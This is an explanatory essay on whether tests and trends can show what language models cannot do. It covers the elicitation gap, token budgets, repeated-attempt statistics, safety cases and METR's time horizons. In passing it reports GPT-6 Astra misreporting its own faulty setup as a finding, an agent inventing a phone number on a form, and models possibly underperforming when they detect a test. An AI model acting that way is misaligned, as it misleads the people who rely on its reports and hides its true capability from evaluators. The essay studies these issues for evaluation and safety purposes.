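Carlini cites research in which LLMs trained only on weak players' chess games learned to play at a higher level than any game they had seen. This suggests that a model trained to imitate people can do better than those people, even though it seems natural that it never could.

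For example, suppose weak players find the good move in some position 60% of the time and otherwise make a variety of mistakes. A model trained on their games will give the good move a probability of about 60%. If it always plays the most probable move, it will find the good one every time. In effect, it takes a vote among the players, and their mistakes are split among different moves. This fails in positions where most weak players make the same mistake, so there is a limit to how far a model can surpass its examples through this kind of imitation.

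Reinforcement learning removes even that restriction. A program that plays Go against itself can reward whatever wins, so nobody has to show it a better game than its own. Carlini sees little fundamental difference between this and how DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with known answers. Both methods need some way to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

### Producing new knowledge

Carlini thought producing new knowledge might be the last barrier, but found this hard to state precisely because most new ideas are old ideas applied to a different problem. Bouchard wrote in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (October 2025) that models had generated trillions of tokens without producing a novel scientific discovery or theoretical insight.

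Seven months later OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. The Navier-Stokes problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Williams also reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, far sooner than most forecasters expected.

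The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a formula's estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams reports that the next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work on the proof, starting in an easier mathematical setting and then moving to another where he thought he might combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore stronger evidence about what a mathematician and an LLM can do together than about what an LLM can do alone. Other results depended less on one person's guidance. *Following the “mathocalypse,”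 mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) describes companies putting thousands of agents to work on a single problem and taking hours to solve questions that had occupied mathematicians for decades.

It is less clear whether the Riemann proof contains a new idea. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof refutes the claim that LLMs would never establish an important new truth, but mathematicians will have to finish reading it before anyone can judge whether it contains a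 deep new idea, which some people said LLMs would never have.

### What models still fail at

While these proofs were appearing, Epoch AI found that no model it tested could reliably do its staff's ordinary work. According to Mantell and Stewart, in October 2026 Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research planning. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

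Epoch's researchers then graded the work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because a manager would reject or send back all of this work. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, since they may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones.

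GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, when a competent researcher would have suspected the setup.

In November Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

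Two features of the test limit what a reader can conclude from "none". The test allowed one attempt without help, and a model might do much better with a manager's comments, as new employees often do. Epoch also removed a task, making a basic chart, before the October results because Fable 5.1 could already do it, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove the tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will be ones that models fail.

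### Does the next line have to fall?

Models have passed earlier proposed limits, but that doesn't guarantee they will pass the next one. In a 2024 Vox column, republished by Portside as *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a journalist who had covered AI for six years recalls experts who said that deep learning would never be useful for programming. The journalist bookmarks confident claims about what LLMs can't do, and finds "reasonably often" that a leading model can already do what the claim ruled out.

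Models have passed proposed limits reasonably often, but not always, and readers mostly hear about the limits that were passed. Suppose sceptics had proposed 100 limits in 2021 and models had since passed 40 of them. Articles about the sceptics would quote some of those 40, because a confident mistake makes a good story. A reader who saw only those articles would conclude that models pass every proposed limit, although 60 still held.

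Events can disprove a claim that LLMs will never do something, but they can't confirm it by any particular date. A list of "never" claims that events have settled will therefore consist entirely of mistakes, as would a similar list about how fast people can run.

Claims with dates avoid the problem because they can turn out right as well as wrong. In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried handing his own work tasks to AI and forecast when it would be able to do each one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives a 10% chance that AI would reproduce an interactive web interface for a complex economic model on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. It gives a 5% chance that AI would be able to analyse data and write a publishable article, with two rounds of comments from colleagues, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the turn of 2029.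 A few hundred forecasts like these from different people would be better evidence about proposed limits than a list of famous mistakes.

The limits that models have passed may also have been the easier ones. People tend to notice tasks just beyond what current models can do, and a modest improvement is enough to bring those tasks within reach. If models pass the easier limits first, the remaining ones will be harder on average, and the past rate will overstate how quickly models will pass them.

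The history gives good reason to distrust limits based on whether a task feels as if it needs real intelligence. Carlini, a specialist in the field, used that method and was badly wrong. A sceptic who uses it to propose a new limit has given almost no evidence that the limit will hold. But the failure of a bad argument for a limit doesn't show that there is no limit. Carlini still believes that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential progress, though he says he has no idea what.

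### Moving the line

When a model passes a proposed limit, people often say that the task was never a proper test. Carlini recalls that people once considered chess a uniquely human ability, and later expected that any program able to write poetry or discuss history would have to be generally intelligent. Programs now do all three, and few people think this settles whether they are generally intelligent.

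Moving a limit after a machine passes it is sometimes just a refusal to admit a mistake, but people also learn from the result. Chess programs showed that a machine can play superbly without being able to do much else, which nobody could be sure of before such programs existed. ARC Prize moved the line in a reasonable way with its successive tests. It published each one with scores for people and for current models, so everyone could see what had to change.

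The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on a further result about the Navier-Stokes equations, told an audience at MIT that "for math to be important, it has to have human understanding". By that standard, a proof that nobody can read is not yet important mathematics. Many mathematicians valued explanation over bare proof long before any LLM could prove anything, so the standard was not invented after LLMs passed an earlier limit. It is fair to judge a person's standard by whether they held it before the model succeeded, which is easy to check if they wrote it down in advance.

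Enthusiasts can redefine thresholds too. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. Bouchard's definition requires an AI to match people at learning from one example, at reliability and at coping with new situations, so a model could meet Mollick's definition without meeting Bouchard's.

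### The sceptical case in December 2026

Parts of Bouchard's essay have aged badly. Bouchard did not expect agents to improve rapidly, and suggested a newly released video game as a test that LLMs were sure to fail. The essay's criticism of benchmarks has held up much better. Bouchard objected that nearly all benchmarks consist of tasks that software can grade, although most intellectual work can't be graded that way.

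The proposed limits that models exceeded most dramatically fit this objection. An ARC puzzle has a right answer, a chess game has a winner, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. In each case a developer can reward success automatically during training, and an agent can try thousands of times and keep whatever passes. Nobody has a program that decides whether a research plan is worth a year of work. A model could judge the plan, but Hong found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which suggests that it would often approve the wrong one. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

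Low scores on professional work give sceptics some support. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark in fields such as law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. They built it to be hard for the best models, so the low score partly reflects their choice of tasks.

The sceptical case explains why progress on open-ended work may be slower, but it doesn't show that progress will stop. Software can't easily grade essays for coherence either, but models learned to write coherent ones, partly from people's judgements of their answers. Between Epoch's two rounds, the best Claude model's score rose from 65% to 82%, while the best OpenAI model stayed at 65%. If the rounds are comparable, one developer found a way to improve its models quite quickly on work that only people can grade. A sceptic could still turn the case into a bound by naming an open-ended task,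 a date and a standard of quality, and explaining why better human feedback won't be enough to reach that standard by then.

### Who has to prove what?

Carlini argues that anyone who says they can build a machine that does everything better than people has to show that it is possible, and can't just reply that nobody has proved it impossible. But he leaves open whether doubters have to explain why a trend will stop once it has held while scale grew a millionfold and someone predicts that it will hold for another thousandfold.

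The dispute is easier to settle if more confident claims need stronger support, whichever side makes them. Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that a fair description of today's LLMs would have sounded absurd in 2018, and that the next approach might develop just as fast. Bouchard answered that a lot of progress in seven years doesn't mean enough progress to reach AGI. His answer is a good reason to doubt a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2032, but it is far too weak to justify a probability below 0.1%, which would need a reason as strong as the one that rules out reaching the moon by balloon.

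Someone who gives AGI by 2032 a 99.9% chance needs evidence as strong as that confidence, and a list of proposed limits that models have passed isn't enough. Someone who thinks there is a substantial chance either way needs less evidence, but still has to give reasons for the numbers. When we don't know where the limits lie, it is equally unwise to rule out a capability or to count on one.

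## Can tests show what a model cannot do?

A sceptic who claims that models will not be able to do a particular task by a particular date usually wants test results to support the claim. One success on a fair test proves that a model can do the task, but a failure, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", shows only that the model failed with one setup. Testers have time to try only a few setups.

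*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can't establish upper bounds on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out everything a model can do. One of its examples is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Other researchers then gave models tools and a chain of thought, among other changes, and raised scores on the benchmark by up to 20 times. The 5% score was accurate for the original setup, but it greatly understated what language models could do.

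The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it could get with the best elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows what the best elicitation would be, but experimenters can compare a weak setup with a stronger one.

### How much the setup matters

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to estimate the size of the gap in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results on "post-training enhancements", techniques that improve a model after its main training. These include better prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and small amounts of extra training on well-chosen data.

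To compare such different techniques, they worked out how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computation C, plus the technique, does as well as a plain model trained with a larger amount C′, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. For example, researchers had trained a fairly small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore more than 20, and the extra training took only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

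Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and needed no training, though it made each answer about ten times as expensive.

These estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and people who invent a technique tend to publish the benchmarks where it does best. A high gain can also mean that extra training computation does little to improve scores on that benchmark. Developers now train models to write a chain of thought and use tools, so today's models already include some of the 2023 gains.

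In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested whether the gap had closed as models improved, using five models and three scaffolds. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. The simplest scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second had it write a full plan before it started, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

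On the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, but by only 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the strongest Claude model gained the most from a structured scaffold on these tasks. Tools may explain some of the difference, because the simplest scaffold had a different set from the other two.

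Starace also cites an earlier comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks models can complete, treats its published figures as lower bounds because of differences this large.

### When more computation helps

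Testers also decide how many tokens a model may use before they record a failure. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raised these limits far above the usual level in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The table gives the average gains for six models in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

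| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

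The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. Even so, scores at the usual limits clearly understated what the models could do.

A flat curve shows only that one way of adding computation has stopped working, not that models have reached their limit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, using more tokens barely improved the models' results. But when McFadyen and colleagues let the models revise their answers and counted the best version, the share of cases with an above-median answer rose by about 14 points.

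A tester learns more from a curve that is still rising, because it means the test ended too early. McFadyen and colleagues gave ten models security exercises that required breaking into a system and finding hidden text. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets, so a test with a fixed, low limit may understate progress more with each generation.

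### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose a tester asks a model 60 times to break into a practice network, and the model fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is about 4.6% when p is 5%. A model with a success rate of 5% or more would therefore fail all 60 attempts less than one time in twenty, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%.

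A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. So even after the tester's 60 failures, the model could still have a 99% chance of getting an attacker into the network within 100 attempts.

As a rule of thumb, after n failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. For an attacker to have less than a 5% chance of any success in 100 attempts, the success rate must be below about 0.05% per attempt. The tester would need roughly 5,800 failures in a row to be 95% confident of that.

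Even this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester's software gave the model the wrong address for the network, all 60 attempts failed for the same reason and count as no more than one. The calculation also covers only the setup the tester used, so it can't show what would happen with a better scaffold.

Repeated attempts matter most when someone can recognise a success. An attacker knows when a break-in has worked, and a programmer can run a test. Somebody who asks for legal advice 100 times may not know which few answers are good. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this matters by letting models submit many answers to each question in Humanity's Last Exam. When the experimenters told the models whether each answer was right, submissions after the first raised the share of questions with a correct answer by 25 percentage points. Without that feedback the share rose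 by 9 points, and even that figure counts a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct.

The result also depends on how a tester divides the computation. With the same total number of tokens, models solved 42% of these questions in one long attempt, but 61% in at least one of ten shorter attempts. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newest models did better with one long attempt. A tester who tries only one of these methods may miss a success that the other would have produced.

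### When a model succeeds only after more training

A tester can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. In the cases Davidson and colleagues studied, this typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost, so many more people could afford it than could afford to build a leading model.

A model's scores before post-training are a poor guide to what it could do afterwards. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares base models with the best results that post-trained models reached for the same amount of training computation. Those best results rose fairly steadily with computation, but some base models trained with more computation scored lower than smaller ones.

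If a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, it may be unclear whether the training drew out an ability or added a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes the term "elicitation" for training that makes an already reachable behaviour more reliable, and "creation" for training that brings a new behaviour within reach. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts already has some ability but would fail every attempt in a 60-attempt test 94% of the time.

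An upper bound on what a model can do depends partly on who can train it further. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so a bound on that model has to include whatever cheap training could add. If a company keeps the weights secret and offers no fine-tuning, the bound can exclude those gains, provided nobody steals the weights.

### Obstacles that have nothing to do with the task

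An agent that can do a job may still fail a test because a website asks it to prove that it's human. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists such failures among the reasons benchmarks can understate ability. Another reason is cost, since nobody can afford to give each of hundreds of tasks the budget that a single difficult project might need.

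The same benchmarks can also overstate ability. A developer can train a model on any task precise enough to score automatically, and the model may then do well on similar test questions without being much use elsewhere. Test questions also leak into training data. And benchmarks leave out much of the difficulty of real work, such as vague instructions. A benchmark score may therefore overstate how well a model does in ordinary use and still understate what it could do with plenty of money and some help.

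Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding open-world evaluations, in which experimenters give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in the real world, help it past obstacles that are irrelevant to the ability they want to measure, and read the records of what it did. In their first experiment, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to make a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

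People had to step in five times. Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold caused four of these interventions, and only one was the agent's fault, when it lost track of login details it had already received. An automatic benchmark might have counted any of the five as a failure. The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form and that the app's sound switch did nothing, problems that a simple pass would have hidden.

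The run cost about $1,000. Making and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that one success shows what is possible but not how often the agent would succeed, and that human help can make it hard to tell how much the agent did itself. A failure in such an experiment would be even harder to interpret. By the same calculation as before, one failed attempt shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 95%. Epoch AI's one-attempt tests are therefore good evidence that the models weren't reliable across the set of tasks, but weak evidence that a model could never do a particular task.

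### Old models in new papers

Many published findings about what "AI" can't do come from models that were already out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, and found 112,303 papers on LLMs published between January 2022 and April 2026. They then used a language model to pick out, from the titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in areas such as medicine, law, programming and education. They checked the model's work against a sample they had coded themselves.

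One study compared the best model tested in each paper with the best model on the market at the time of the test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. Across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores roughly 8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months earlier. The median gap was growing by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model a paper tested was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

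The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed delay between testing and publication. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a delay of 180 days. Assuming other delays, from none to a full year, gave medians between 3.8 and 14.8 points. In the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median was only 3.52 points. The typical paper was behind in every version of the calculation, but perhaps by much less than the main figure.

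Many papers also leave out how the researchers ran the model. Among papers with full text available, only 21% of those testing a model with an optional reasoning mode reported whether it was on. Only about 6% of those testing a model that could use tools reported whether it had access to any. Yet roughly half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at diagnosis" may not learn that the researchers tested a cheap model without web search or chain of thought.

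Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many findings would change with a better model. They also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones. Even so, using an old model matters more for negative findings. A much stronger model can probably do any task that GPT-4o could, but a paper that found GPT-4o couldn't do a task leaves open whether any later model can.

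### What would justify a claim of inability?

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no set of tests can rule out every untried method. A company about to release a model still has to judge whether the model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. A narrower claim may be enough for that decision, such as that people with certain resources won't get such help from the model before a certain date.

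A claim that a model cannot do something has to state who might use the model, with what tools and money, and how hard the testers tried to match those users. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. It recommends that testers document how they tried to draw out the model's abilities and let independent reviewers read the records of individual runs. It also treats fine-tuning as useful evidence that the testers tried hard enough. A model may underperform when it detects signs of a test.

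Companies don't always explain why their testing effort was sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company half marks on this point. Its policy lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools as methods, but offers no evidence that the company's testers would try as hard as a likely attacker.

Google DeepMind accepts that testers have no clear point at which to stop trying to draw out a model's abilities, because they could always find another way to improve its performance. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the company thinks this would probably be too cautious and a poor use of effort that could go into other safety work. It leaves open how much effort is enough.

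A safety margin can make up for some of this uncertainty. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded just 10% of the time, and considered the warning level reached if the model passed half of the tasks. Testers can also build in a margin by making the task easier than it would be in real life. If a model still fails when an expert has done the first half of the work, small improvements in prompting are unlikely to enable it to complete the whole task.

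Comparing related skills can also help, because testers can't test everything. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) argues that a claim of inability must either cover every skill that could lead to the harm or rest on good reason to believe that a model that fails the tests that were run would also fail the others. Such a link between tests is often hard to establish because models' abilities can be very uneven. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that it fell short of Epoch's standard for office work. Failure at one kind of difficult work is therefore weak evidence of failure at another, unless past models have tended to gain the two skills together.

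The claim also needs an expiry date, because people will write better scaffolds for the same model, and cheaper computation will let them make more attempts. A usable statement, again with invented details, might read:

"This model completed none of our 40 network attacks with the tools and scaffolds listed, up to $10,000 of computation per attempt, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. It also failed all 40 when an expert had carried out the first half of the steps. Earlier models succeeded on these easier versions at least six months before they succeeded on the full attacks. We will repeat the tests by 1 June 2027, or sooner if a new scaffold raises the model's score on related security tasks by ten points."

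If the repeat test goes badly, a company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict access or add a safeguard it tied to a threshold in advance. A company can't take back weights it has published, so it needs a much larger margin before releasing them.

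## Can trends show where progress will stop?

Anyone who promises to repeat a test by next June is guessing how much models will improve by then, and most people base that guess on a trend. Some also use the trend to estimate an upper bound. Since nothing grows exponentially forever, they fit a curve that levels off and take the level it approaches as the bound.

### Two curves with different ceilings

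The usual choice is a logistic curve, or S-curve, which grows exponentially at first and slows as it nears a ceiling. If it starts at 1 and has a ceiling of K, its value after t doubling times is K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ). The table compares two such curves with the same initial doubling time.

| Doubling times | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 |
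| 10 | 91 | 929 |

After three doubling times, the curves differ by about 7%, although one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other. After ten doubling times, they differ by a factor of ten, but by then the lower curve has almost stopped growing, so the slowdown is visible without a forecast.

A forecaster would need measurements accurate to within a few percent to tell the curves apart early, but measurements of AI are much rougher. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that interval is 2.3 times the estimate. An error that large in a single measurement could hide the difference between the two curves until about the seventh doubling, when the lower curve has already passed half its ceiling.

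METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own results. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

A trend that hasn't slowed can provide a lower bound on the ceiling of progress, but not an upper bound. A logistic curve still grows at 90% of its original rate when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and at 50% when it reaches half. So if progress follows such a curve and nobody can detect any slowing, the ceiling is probably at least twice the current level.

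### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are the most precise trends in the field. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fit gave L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where L is the model's average prediction error, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in its training text.

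For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives an error of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the error to 1.81. The probability the model typically gives to the actual next token then rises from about 14% to about 16%.

The constant E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because some words, such as the name a novelist chooses for a character, can't be predicted with certainty. E looks like the ceiling that people hope to find in a trend, but it is hard to estimate precisely. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* and got 1.82 instead of 1.69.

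E is also a limit only on how well a model predicts text. The formula gives the average error over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. The last digit of a long multiplication is one token among thousands, so a model could learn to multiply with hardly any change in its average error. Nobody can tell from a fall of 0.13 in that average whether the model has learned to debug a program. Post-training can also greatly improve a model's skills without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

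### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers once argued about whether new skills could be predicted. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It lists dozens of examples, including three-digit arithmetic. In each one, scores stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities do appear like this, researchers can't predict them from the trend in small models' scores.

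Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the grader accepts only an exact match. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰. Steady improvement on each token then produces a sharp rise in the score, from 0.1% when p is 0.5 to 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99.

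Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they gave partial credit in arithmetic, the jumps in performance mostly became smooth curves.

The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer, such as an accountant, who can't use a total with one wrong digit. But a forecaster can extend the smooth curve of per-digit accuracy, as long as somebody has measured it. If a model gets each of ten digits right half the time, a tester who counts only exact matches will probably record no successes in 200 questions, and might report that the model lacks an ability it is close to having.

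Later attempts to predict benchmark scores have had mixed results. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step method. The developers first used the amount of training computation to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct answers on a science benchmark. They then converted that probability into a score, using the relationship between the two in other models. The method extrapolated across a ten-thousandfold increase in computation and only slightly underestimated the final score. However, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at many tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

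A single benchmark also covers only a narrow range of ability. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, bad and terrible models both score 0%, so the scores can't separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which they built to get around this, makes long trends easier to follow, but we couldn't tell from a forecast of a ten-point rise which new tasks models will be able to do.

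### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, because its unit is the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the average (strictly, the geometric mean) of the successful times. Models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve for each model:

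log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable model has a higher a, and b describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The model is usually several times faster when it succeeds. Its chance of success varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

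In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time at 3.6 months. That raises the horizon's yearly growth from about threefold to about tenfold.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models could do nearly everything in its task set, so it had to find longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says that a forecast for the end of the year already looked too low by March. It gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. At the November pace, models would take about 13 months to go from the bottom of that interval to the top. METR's November update added tasks that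 would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

An exponential trend can give useful dates for planning, but it can't show where progress will stop, because an exponential has no upper limit. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours. For its successors to reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, takes about 3.4 doublings, which is a year at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. Reaching a year of full-time work takes about two years at the faster rate and about four at the slower one.

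### Which conclusions survive reanalysis?

Under the formula for p, each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones. Elsewhere it was close to a straight line. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat section mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4 and shortly after.

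Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. They calculated an ability score for each model without converting task difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly.

A plateau or a sudden jump on METR's chart might come from how difficulty grows with task length, rather than from a change in how fast models are improving. If a 300-hour task is hardly more difficult for models than a 30-hour one, a modest improvement could make the measured horizon leap. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall while models are still improving.

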